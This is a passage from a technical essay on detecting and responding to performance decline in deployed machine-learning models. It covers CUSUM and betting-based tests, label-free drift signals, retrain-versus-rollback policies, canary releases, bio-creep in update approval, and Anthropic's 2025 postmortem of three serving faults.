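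A decline that affects only some claims is even harder to detect. The insurer would do better to keep separate sums only for groups where an error is serious, and audit more cases in those groups, than to run one for every type of claim. With ten types, it would have to add 2.3 to h to keep the overall guarantee on false alarms. If each type supplied only 20 labels a day, a rise from 5% to 7% in one of them would then take about six months of labels to detect.

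### What can be watched before labels arrive

An insurer that doesn't want to wait 30 days can monitor the incoming claims, the share the model rejects, or the model's confidence in its scores. None of these signals directly measures errors, and a change in inputs, such as a surge in roof claims after a storm, may be harmless. A harmful change may also leave the inputs as they were. If fraudsters learn to file claims that look exactly like honest ones, monitoring inputs alone can't detect the change.

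*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) studies harmful changes of this kind in a simulation built from a survey on mental health in the technology industry. The simulation strengthens or weakens causal relationships in the data and records how the classifier performs. The paper reports that this exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not reveal. The method also gives a "breaking point", the smallest change in a relationship that pushes the model below a chosen performance floor. An operator could use it before release to decide which relationships need frequent labels, provided the simulation models the causes correctly. The method assumes linear relationships and no unmeasured common causes, and hospital or insurance data are unlikely to meet those assumptions.

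Disagreement between models is a more selective signal than a change in inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model that can generate many slightly different versions of its last layer. On familiar data, they measure how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate. They repeat this on many samples to learn the normal range, and flag a deterioration if the highest rate on new cases is unusually high. The versions should agree where the training data make the answer clear and differ on unfamiliar cases, where errors are more likely. The tests included hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They prove that the method catches harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data change. If the inputs look the same and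 only the right answers differ, as with the fraudsters, the method will miss the decline because the versions will agree as much as before.

Whether a trigger catches a slow decline also depends on what it compares new data with. If the insurer compares each month's claims with the previous month's, a gradual change may never look large. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* notes that the difference disappears once both windows contain only data from after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same weakness in some tests that rank each new case among all the cases seen so far. As changed cases enter the comparison group, later changed cases start to look typical. Comparing new cases with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the test must then allow for the set's sampling error.

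Many input changes are harmless, so an alarm on inputs is weak grounds for switching a model off. It is a better reason to get labels quickly. If auditors can settle 1,000 recent claims a day without the usual wait, they will have the 3,060 labels in just over three days.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM guarantees only an average interval between false alarms, so a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually produce one. Other tests limit the chance of ever producing a false alarm, however long they run and however often somebody checks them. Many of these tests work like a series of bets. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) applies the idea to a service that answers each question with a short list of candidate answers. A list that omits the right answer counts as a miss. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each question,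 bets that the service misses more often than its permitted rate. While the service keeps to that rate, the gambler's expected wealth cannot grow, whatever the betting strategy. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is therefore at most one in 20, even if the operator checks it after every question.

This is closely related to CUSUM. If the insurer's permitted rate is 5% and it bets optimally for a 7% error rate, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each correct decision by 0.979. The logarithms of those factors are 0.336 and −0.021, the same as the steps in CUSUM. Unlike CUSUM's score, the wealth never resets. With a fixed bet, 10,000 healthy claims would leave the gambler with almost nothing, and a later decline would take a very long time to show. Dubey and Huo limit such losses by adjusting each bet to past outcomes. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis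 Testing* (2026) instead starts a new test with every case and raises the alarm when any test reaches its threshold. A test that starts on the day of the decline has no earlier losses to recover, but the operator gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

The operator also doesn't need to know the exact error rate after a decline. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that the same kind of delay law holds for any loss between 0 and 1 when the operator knows only an upper limit on the loss's normal average.

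In a replay of stored exam answers from a small language model, Dubey and Huo set the total false alarm budget at 5%. All 210 runs with a harmful change set off the alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change did. They also proved that late labels slow detection but leave the false alarm guarantee intact, as long as the system doesn't change during monitoring and the lateness is unrelated to whether the answer was right.

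The hospital could easily violate that condition. If the ranking model gives a patient a low risk score and the patient dies two days later, the hospital knows at once that the model was wrong. It can confirm a correct low score only after the full two weeks. If staff enter each outcome as soon as they know it, the model's mistakes will be overrepresented in the early labels. Staff should hold back every outcome until that patient's two weeks are over.

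Changes to the system add chances for error, just as repeated looks do. Suppose an operator certifies each new version with a test that has a 5% chance of being wrong. After 100 independent tests, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong exceeds 99%. Dubey and Huo instead divide a single 5% chance of error among all the versions tested, including those the operator discards.

When labels are scarce rather than late, a second model can supply some. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one true label with 15 machine-made labels at each step. They first estimate the error rate from the machine-made labels. They then measure how far these labels are off on average in the cases that also have true labels, and correct the estimate by that amount. A poor labelling model makes the estimate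 noisier but does not bias it.

The combined method raised the alarm only modestly earlier than true labels alone. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, against 530 with true labels alone. In an image test, the error rate passed the level at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800 respectively, while a method with no true labels never raised the alarm. Stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms, and with the best one the alarm in the question-answering test came at about step 450. The delays are long partly because the method monitors the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long healthy period dilutes a recent decline. The tests also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital.

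### Why general-purpose models are harder to monitor

The insurer's model does one job, and an auditor can eventually mark each decision right or wrong. A general-purpose language model may write code for one user and summarise a contract for the next. Its overall error rate, if anyone could measure it, would change with the mix of requests even if the model got no worse at any task. The same thing happened with the ranking model when the hospital opened a ward for the elderly. The operator therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of task, which leaves few labelled examples for estimating each one.

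Many answers also have no single correct version, so operators often use another language model as a grader. If the grader's supplier updates it, the measured error rate may change even though the monitored model has not. The operator can check for this by having each new version of the grader regrade a fixed set of old answers. Zhang and colleagues' method should in principle also correct for such a change if the same version grades the cases with and without true labels, but their experiments compared different graders and did not replace one during monitoring.

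Changes in what users ask do not affect results on a fixed set of test questions, but those questions may not resemble real requests and may run on different servers from the ones users reach. Users often notice a fault first because they try far more tasks than any test set contains. However, complaints are hard to use as a trigger because their number also rises with the number of users and with press coverage, and only some of the people who receive a bad answer report it.

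### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, had all of these difficulties in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a period of poor answers to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | Corrected routing from 4 September, completed on the company's own platform by 16 September |
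| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

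Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The company already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first. It gives several reasons why these did not reveal the problem:

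- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty answer could still pass an evaluation.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily.
- The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the answers that had gone wrong.

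The company also had no clear way to connect complaints to specific changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine.

The fault would have been hard to detect with CUSUM in its early stage. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail and, to overstate the fault's effect, every request that reaches the wrong server fails. With 0.8% of requests affected, the failure rate rises to about 5.8%. At the insurer's threshold, a test tuned to that rise would need about 20,000 graded answers. With 16% affected, the failure rate is about 20%, and a test tuned to that rate would need about 80. Comparing failure rates between groups of servers could have revealed the fault much sooner, because the failures would have been concentrated in one group.

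In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler error. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result depended on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September.

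Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a release check for unexpected characters, which are far easier to test for than a general loss of quality. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their examples had helped isolate the faults. The engineers never reproduced the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too.

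## Once a trigger fires, should the operator wait, retrain or roll back?

An alarm shows that something has probably become worse, but it doesn't show what to do about it. If the insurer's CUSUM test signals that the error rate has risen from 5% to 7%, the insurer can keep the current model running while it gathers evidence, train a new model on recent claims, or restore the previous version. The right choice depends on the cause:

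| Cause | Wait | Retrain | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has changed, for example because fraudsters have a new method | Errors continue | Repairs the model once enough new cases have labels | The earlier version knows nothing of the new method either |
| The input data are corrupted | Errors continue until someone repairs the data feed | Teaches the model the fault | Helps only if the current version learned from corrupted data |
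| A recent update was bad | Errors continue | Slow, and may repeat the mistake | Undoes the damage |
| False alarm | Correct | Costs money and risks a worse model | Loses whatever the update had improved |

It makes sense for the insurer to check the input data first, because this is quick and needs no labels, and retraining on corrupted claims would turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. The insurer should then look for a recent update. If it finds neither a data fault nor a suspicious update, the most likely explanation is real drift, which takes the longest to repair.

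### Three conditions for retraining

Sadeghian and colleagues built rules of this kind into an automatic method called Retrain-Alert-Rollback. It retrains only when three conditions hold together:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm and estimated when the change began.
- Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases, all from after that estimated start.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

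To measure the fall in accuracy, the method compares the latest 500 labelled cases with 1,000 from before the change. It skips the 200 cases just before the estimated start of the change, because detectors often react late and those cases may already come from after it. On a stream with one abrupt change, skipping these cases cut the error in the estimate of earlier accuracy from 8.1 points to 0.3. It helped much less where old patterns kept returning, and the error there was still 31 points, six times the fall the method was meant to detect.

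If there is an alarm but the other conditions aren't met, the method alerts staff, keeps the current model running, and makes monitoring more sensitive for a while. Retraining can start later if enough labels arrive while the alarm is still active.

### The two-stage canary release

The drop in accuracy shows how much the old model has lost but not how much a new one would regain, so the method tests each new model in a canary release. In the first stage, the new model handles one case in five, and the stage ends once 300 of those cases have labels. In the second, it handles every case, and the stage ends once 600 have labels.

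To replace the old model, the new one must show some evidence of being better. The method looks only at cases that exactly one of the two models got right, and calculates

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

where a is the number that only the new model got right and b the number that only the old model got right. If a is 40 and b is 28, z is 1.46 and the new model passes, because the threshold is 1. If a is 33 and b is 30, z is 0.38, and the method discards the new model and keeps the old one.

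A new model that is only as good as the old one would pass the test about 16% of the time, so passing is weak evidence by ordinary scientific standards. Yet the test can still miss useful improvements. Suppose the insurer's new model brings the error rate back from 7% to 5%, and the two models disagree on 10% of claims. With 600 labels, the new model would fail the test about three times in ten. Reliably detecting a one-point improvement takes between about 1,700 and 6,800 labels, depending on how often the models disagree.

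During the canary release, the method rolls back if the new model falls more than three points below the old one or does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also rolls back if the input data look corrupted, for example if a variable's average has moved more than three standard deviations from normal, or if a variable that usually changes has stuck at one value.

The data check can run without labels, but it must fail several times in a row before the release is ended, so that one odd batch isn't enough. Setting its limits also requires some knowledge of the data. Sadeghian and colleagues found that a single limit on how long a variable may stay constant gave false alarms, because some healthy variables sit at zero for a whole season. They instead set each variable's limit from its own clean history.

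Before labels arrive, disagreement between the old and new models can be a sign of a bad update. But if the world has changed so much that the old answers are now wrong, a correct new model will also disagree with the old one on nearly every case. The method therefore ends a canary release for disagreement only if the new model is also giving everyone the same answer while the old model's answers vary.

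The method compares accuracy several times within each stage without adjusting the margin, which makes needless rollbacks more likely. Unadjusted interim analyses in clinical trials raise the risk of false positives in the same way.

### Why the holding periods differ

After a rollback for corrupted data, the block on retraining lasts until the data look clean or 5,000 cases have passed, whichever comes first. After a rollback for poor performance, it lasts at most 1,500 cases, unless accuracy collapses. Without a block, the system could keep training and rejecting one bad model after another.

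Blocking retraining for the same long period whatever the cause would be simpler, but it could prevent a necessary retraining if the world changed soon after a data fault. The planned test of this was uninformative because neither design was blocking retraining when the real change arrived in any of the 30 runs. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a stream with 2,266 corrupted cases, followed by 500 clean ones and a real change. In all 30 runs, a single 5,000-case block was still in force at the change, while the cause-specific block had ended 146 cases before it. Average accuracy was 62.5% with the single block and 67.0% with the cause-specific ones. The rule for ending a block can therefore matter, but the test doesn't show how often it will, because the researchers designed the stream to produce the difference. If the change had come 200 cases earlier, both designs would have been blocking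 retraining.

### How long a replacement takes

The 6,390 cases that the method needs to confirm a replacement at its default settings break down as follows, with 800 cases of label delay in each step:

| Step | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gather labels for training | 800 + 70% of 2,700 | 2,690 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 300 ÷ 0.2 | 2,300 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
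| Total | | 6,390 |

Detecting the drift adds to the delay only if it takes more than 2,690 cases, because labels accumulate during detection. If the world changes again within 6,390 cases, the new model may be out of date before it has passed. One of the test streams reversed every 2,253 cases, so the method could not keep up.

The wait would be much longer for the insurer, which audits 200 claims a day and gets the verdicts 30 days later. Its alarm comes 45 days after the decline, when it has enough labels to retrain. With the same label requirements, the first canary stage takes 37.5 days, because only 40 of the audited claims each day go to the new model, and the second takes 33. Confirmation comes about 116 days after the decline, and 90 of those days are label delay. The old model also handles four-fifths of claims during the first stage, which adds 6,000 errors to the 9,000 made before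 the alarm. An insurer with strong evidence that the old model is failing might reasonably give the new one more than a fifth of the traffic.

### Tests on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives on 13 data streams. Eight were public datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to such data. The alternatives were doing nothing, only issuing alerts, retraining every 2,700 cases, retraining at every drift alarm and releasing the new model immediately, retraining at every drift alarm but using a canary release, and weighing the cost before retraining.

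Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. The cost ratio is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one error. The researchers assumed that a rollback costs a fifth as much as a retraining and that an alert costs a twentieth as much.

They had predicted that their method would be the best on most streams and at most cost ratios, but it wasn't. At a cost ratio of 1, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every alarm had the best average score, or tied for it, on every stream. This isn't surprising, because at that ratio one retraining is weighted the same as one wrong prediction.

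The method did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm and doing nothing when the cost ratio was within a certain range (41 to 1,013, 146 to 1,706, 162 to 1,984 and 237 to 961). Below each range, retraining cost little enough to be worth doing often, and above it the best choice was to do nothing. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether there was one depended on which cases the canary release happened to send to the new model.

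If a wrong decision costs the insurer $50 and a retraining with all its checks costs $10,000, the ratio is 200, which falls within three of the four ranges. The researchers' main comparison covered ratios from 0.1 to 5, which they acknowledge was probably too low. The ranges vary so much between streams that an operator can't borrow one from somebody else's data. The operator can't borrow the settings either, because sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% gained 12,384 points on one stream and lost 2,945 on another.

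The time calculation gave some indication of where the method would work. At a cost ratio of 1, the method beat the policy of retraining at every alarm on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart. On the four streams where changes were too close together, it lost on three and had no clear advantage on the other. But there were only seven streams, and one of the two wins became a loss when the researchers used a different learning algorithm.

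### The case against the canary release

Removing the canary release raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams at a cost ratio of 1. It also removed rollback, because this method can roll back only during a canary release. During canary releases, the method had been rejecting many models that would have helped. On the forest data, it retrained 61 times per run with a canary and 99 times without one, and it scored 14,242 points more without one over 581,012 cases. If we ignore the cost of alerts and rollbacks, the canary would have been worthwhile there only if a retraining cost about 370 times as much as an error.

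Rollback also did worse than retraining in the test that the researchers designed for it. They corrupted flight data subtly enough to escape the automatic check, for example by changing the units of some values. The method rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. But it scored 25,819 points lower than retraining at every alarm did, and 23,361 lower than scheduled retraining, a loss equal to 4–5% of all cases. One reason is that it trains new models as soon as 70% of the labels are in, so they learn from fewer examples.

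The design of that stream probably matters too. The corruption was permanent, so retraining on corrupted data prepared the model for the inputs it would keep receiving. Retraining does the most damage when someone repairs a temporary fault after the model has adapted to it. On a stream with temporary corruption followed by real drift, the method beat the policy of retraining at every alarm by only 207 points over about 45,000 cases, and it still lost to scheduled retraining.

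These results are a good reason not to assume that a canary release is worthwhile, but they don't settle the question for a hospital, because the score counts every error equally. Suppose that in a year a canary release causes 5,000 needless nurse visits by delaying good updates, and stops one bad update that would have missed ten dying patients. The hospital would make 4,990 fewer errors without the canary release, but should keep it if it considers a missed patient worse than 500 needless visits.

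The experiments give only limited support to the idea that canary releases prevent disasters. Adding a canary release to a policy of retraining at every alarm reduced the worst temporary drop in accuracy on six of the 13 streams. But accuracy counts all errors equally, and none of the streams contained a rare mistake far more serious than the others.

The method also has no way to roll back a new model after it has passed both stages and been fully released, so a fault that appears later can lead only to an alert or another retraining. Anthropic's rollbacks in September 2025 undid faults that had already reached its users. An operator who adopts this method needs a separate rule for rollback after release. The operator also needs a fallback for when the data fail during normal operation, because the current model goes on making predictions from them.

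### Weighing the cost before retraining

The cost-aware alternative in the same experiments retrains after an alarm only if

accuracy lost × cases expected before the next alarm ≥ cost ratio

If the insurer expects the next drift in 90 days, a two-point loss of accuracy over 900,000 claims would mean 18,000 errors, while the expense of retraining is equivalent to only 200. The insurer should retrain, though late labels and the risk of a bad new model are reasons for caution. A small insurer with 50 claims a day would avoid only 90 errors by retraining, so it might do better to tolerate the decline.

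At cost ratios of 1 and 10, this simple rule beat Retrain-Alert-Rollback on ten of the 13 streams. At 1,000, it won on seven and lost on five. Two of its losses were severe because it almost stopped retraining, and its accuracy fell to 42.5% on one stream and 25.4% on the other. The rule assumes that the next alarm will come after about the average interval so far, which can greatly underestimate how long an unrepaired model will keep making errors.

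The rule can also defeat its own purpose. On the flight data, it matched the policy of retraining at every alarm until it delayed the 28th retraining by 210 cases. The older model then set off 38 more alarms, compared with 15 under the other policy, and the rule ended up retraining more often.

### Drift2Act: hand over first

Retrain-Alert-Rollback leaves the current model in charge while it investigates. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a method called Drift2Act that instead takes decisions away from a model unless recent labels show that it is safe. It draws a random sample of recent cases, obtains their labels and calculates an upper bound on the error rate:

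upper bound = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is below a set limit, the system carries on or makes a small correction, such as adjusting its confidence scores. If the bound is above the limit, the system passes cases to a fallback such as human review. It then rolls back, or retrains if it has rolled back too recently.

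This reverses the burden of proof in CUSUM, which treats a model as healthy until there is evidence that it isn't. The drawback is that it needs many labels. With δ at 5%, a sample error rate of 10% and a limit of 20%, the formula requires about 850. The insurer would need about 30,000, or 150 days of audits, to show that a model with a 5% error rate was below 7%. Repeated checks require even more. When labels arrive late, the bound also describes cases from before the delay, so the insurer would be certifying last month's performance.

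In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, the limit was an error rate of 20%:

| Policy | Steps above the limit | Steps until recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Constant small adjustments | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The bound clearly helped, but part of the advantage comes from how Lamaakal and colleagues scored the policies. When the system hands a case over, that case no longer counts towards its error rate, even if the person who takes it makes a mistake. They also set the cost of handing over at only 0.3 units, against 12 for a retraining. The cost of human review would be much higher in a hospital with two nurses on the night shift.

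Drift2Act estimates what kind of drift is under way, but uses the estimate only to choose among the mild corrections. Once the model looks unsafe, it tries rollback first whatever the cause, although an earlier version is unlikely to help if the world has changed. Its list of causes also leaves out corrupted data and bad updates. The immediate handover is worth copying where a good fallback exists, but the operator should still look for the cause before choosing between rollback and retraining.

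### How often operators roll back

Rollback is common, but most mitigations take other forms. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that rollback made up 15.2% of mitigations. Reversals of code or library updates accounted for 8.9 percentage points and reversals of configuration changes for the other 6.3. In one case, fine-tuning code had become incompatible with the software that runs the models, and engineers restored the older software for users in certain regions. The 15.2% doesn't measure how often rollback succeeds. It is also limited evidence of how often operators use rollback for slow declines in accuracy, since cloud incidents include outages and shortages of computing capacity.

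*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents in general, found that rollback helped resolve five incidents and extra capacity helped resolve seven. It gives two reasons engineers may hesitate to roll back. First, reversing a release that contained many changes also removes the ones that worked, so a change released alone is much easier to undo. Second, rollback doesn't restore all the data the system has stored. If the insurer's faulty model has rejected 3,000 valid claims, restoring the old version leaves those claims rejected until somebody reopens them.

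There is much less evidence on how long a rollback takes. The switch may be quick, but operators must first find the fault. Anthropic rolled back eight days after its corrupted-output fault began. Researchers could learn more from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which collects 950 incident reports from five cloud systems. Of those reports, 832 record how engineers dealt with the problem.

Operators can also make changes easier to reverse by making them gradually. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta removes input variables from its ad-ranking models. Instead of deleting a variable at once, the system withholds it from a growing share of requests, usually 1–2% more each day, while the models keep learning from new data. If a monitored measure crosses a threshold, the system can pause the removal automatically or restore the variable without retraining.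 In an online test with 50 important variables, gradual removal reduced performance by 0.37%, compared with 0.83% for sudden removal.

A rollout of this kind lasts for weeks, so operators can still reverse it long after a short canary release would have ended. But restoring a variable late in the rollout may not bring back the old performance, because the models will have partly learned to do without it.

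## What if the earlier version is no better?

Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version still works. In the Retrain-Alert-Rollback method of Sadeghian and colleagues, it often doesn't, because when a canary release fails, the method restores the model whose falling accuracy prompted the retraining. This limits the damage from a bad replacement but doesn't fix the falling accuracy.

An earlier version may be no better than the current one for several reasons. The world may have changed since it was trained, and so may the data and software around the model. The earlier version may already contain the same fault. If quality declined gradually over many small updates, the previous version may be nearly as bad as the current one. The earlier version may also have a security weakness that engineers have since fixed.

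### Changed conditions and older faults

The insurer can check whether its old versions still suit current conditions by running them on recent audited claims. The auditors judge the claim itself, so the 200 verdicts they already produce each day can score any number of versions. If an old pattern returns, last winter's version may perform better than last month's. The insurer can score an old version only if it still collects the inputs that version used.

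A fault can also be older than the rollback target. Suppose version 2 of the hospital's ranking model began to treat missing kidney values as normal, but nobody noticed until version 4 was in use and a new ward started sending patients without blood tests. Going back to version 3 would not fix the fault. The hospital can find this out by saving the cases that exposed the fault and running them through the stored versions. If the fault stayed in every version after it appeared, staff can test the middle version first and halve the remaining range each time, which finds the first faulty version among 16 in four tests.

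Sometimes no earlier state was good enough. Michigan's sepsis model was already weak before the pandemic, so undoing the pandemic's effects would not have been enough.

### Ten small losses

Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 90%, and its operator accepts any update that loses no more than one percentage point relative to the current version. If ten updates each lose 0.8 points, all ten pass and accuracy falls to 82%. Going back one version gives 82.8%, and going back three gives 84.4%. The operator would have to go back nine versions to get within a point of the original.

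If the operator had instead compared each update with the original, using the same one-point margin, the first update would have passed at 89.2% and the second would have failed at 88.4%. The total loss is also much easier to measure than the loss from any one update. Suppose that on 5% of cases, one of two consecutive versions is right and the other is wrong. Detecting a loss of 0.8 points at two standard errors then takes about 3,100 labelled cases. If the original and the tenth update differ in this way on 15% of cases, detecting the eight-point loss between them takes about 90.

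Medical researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one accepted.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in software. That year the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had proposed letting manufacturers update learning software without a new review each time if they followed a procedure it had approved in advance. The proposal did not specify how to decide which updates to accept under such a procedure.

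### Which version should an update have to match?

Feng, Emerson and Simon judged each model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. Requiring some improvement does not reliably prevent bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates, because a manufacturer can get round the requirement, even by accident. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapped each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

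Researchers compared two simple rules for approving updates. One tests each update against the first approved model, and the other tests it against the current one. They also designed two rules that limit errors over a long series of updates.

The first of these, called BAC for "bad approval count", treats an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. In the simulations, the rule kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. It tests each proposal against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, which lets it run every test at the same significance level without increasing the overall risk of error. Each proposal uses up part of the 0.2, and that part becomes available again once the proposal has left the window. Spread evenly, this allows each proposal an error rate of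 about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simple rules. If the window were endless, no part of the 0.2 would become available again, and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing.

The other rule, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), allows more mistakes while the system is improving. An approved model becomes a new benchmark when tests show it is better than the last one. The expected number of bad approvals must stay below 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks in the window). With four new benchmarks, the limit rises from 0.2 to 1. A similar limit applies to benchmarks named by mistake. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

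The table gives specificity in three of their simulations, each run 50 times. Sensitivity was within about half a point of it throughout.

| Rule | Updates slowly get worse: final model | Updates improve, then alternately decline and improve: final model | Each update is four points better: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.2% | 79.0% |
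| Test against the first model | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Test against the current model | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Each simple rule failed in a different simulation. When updates slowly got worse, testing against the current model approved about nine of them and lost about seven points. Testing against the first model prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, the first model was so weak that almost any later model could beat it, so testing against it approved about 42 updates and lost much of the improvement. Testing against the current model worked well there because it rejected the declining proposals, which were worse on both measures.

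BAC and BABR did well in both situations, but they approved good updates more slowly. In a fourth simulation, where the manufacturer kept retraining one model on a growing dataset, approving everything gave an average specificity of 92.8%, compared with 85.8% under either BAC or BABR. An operator whose updates are nearly always improvements therefore gives up a lot of performance for this protection. Feng and colleagues also concede that no automatic rule can limit errors forever without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

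All these results assume an unchanging population. When Feng and colleagues let performance rise and fall over time, BAC still made few errors as long as the models kept the same ranking. When the ranking kept reversing, it approved models that looked better only for a while. Its average specificity was 68.7%, against 71.1% for never updating, and at the end of the run it was 14 points behind, though that gap depends on where in the cycle the run stopped. After real drift, perhaps no version can reach 90% any more, so the operator should compare all versions on the same recent cases, rather than today's accuracy with an old score.

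### How long to keep old versions

Operators often discover a fault several updates after it was introduced, and by then the last good version may be gone. They can restore that version only if they have kept it since the faulty one replaced it. After replacing a version, operators should therefore keep it for longer than the longest plausible time needed to detect a fault, plus the time needed to find the cause and choose a version to restore.

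The number of versions follows from how often the operator updates:

earlier versions to keep = (detection time + investigation time) ÷ time between updates, rounded down, + 1

The insurer's monitor takes 88 days to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 6%. If investigation takes another 14 days and the insurer replaces its model every 30 days, it has to keep four earlier versions (102 ÷ 30, rounded down, plus 1). A faulty model that went live on day 0 would have been followed by others on days 30, 60 and 90, so on day 102 the last good model would be four versions back. With weekly updates, the insurer would have to keep 15. Many teams keep only the previous version, which is enough only if they always find faults before the next update.

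There is no obvious limit to how long a slow loss can go undetected. If the ten updates in the earlier example were monthly and the monitor could detect only losses of four points or more, the alarm would come after five months. An operator who had kept three earlier versions could recover 2.4 of the four points. It therefore makes sense to keep the first approved version and the best one so far permanently, as well as the recent ones. Each stored version needs its settings, the code that prepares its inputs and the software libraries it runs on, because a file of model parameters may be unusable without them.

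### When a model changes the data that judge it

Rescoring old versions on recent cases works for the insurer because an auditor's verdict doesn't depend on what the model decided. It is harder for the hospital because nurses act on the ranking, which changes the outcomes in the records.

Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without extra help. Version 4 flags 80 of them by placing them in its top tenth, and nurses prevent 60 of those 80 from deteriorating. Version 3, running unseen in the background, flags 60 of the 100, including 48 who are also on version 4's list. Of the 40 patients who still deteriorate, version 4 had flagged 20 (50%). If help works equally well for everyone on version 4's list, version 3 had flagged 24 (60%), so it looks better in the records. The hospital's 73% trigger would also fire, and a rollback would replace a model that finds 80 of the patients in danger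 with one that finds 60.

Retraining on such records does further damage, because the new model learns that patients with dangerous readings often do well. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records from two large hospital systems. They trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care, changed some recorded deaths to survivals as if the model had prevented those deaths, and retrained it. Each time, they set the model's threshold for 90% sensitivity.

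Feedback reduced average specificity from 60% to 48% when the model's use prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, and to 41% when it prevented half of them. After one retraining, in an unusually bad round, specificity was 27% at the 5% level, compared with 44% without feedback. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. When Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped prevent half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury disappeared from the training data for a new mortality model. The new model's specificity was 54%, compared with 63% when trained on unaffected data. A hospital that replaces a failing model with one from a different supplier may therefore have the same problem if the new model is trained on the same records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive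 models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports similar results from the published version of the study, with relative losses of specificity between 9% and 39% after one retraining and between 8% and 15% for the later mortality model.

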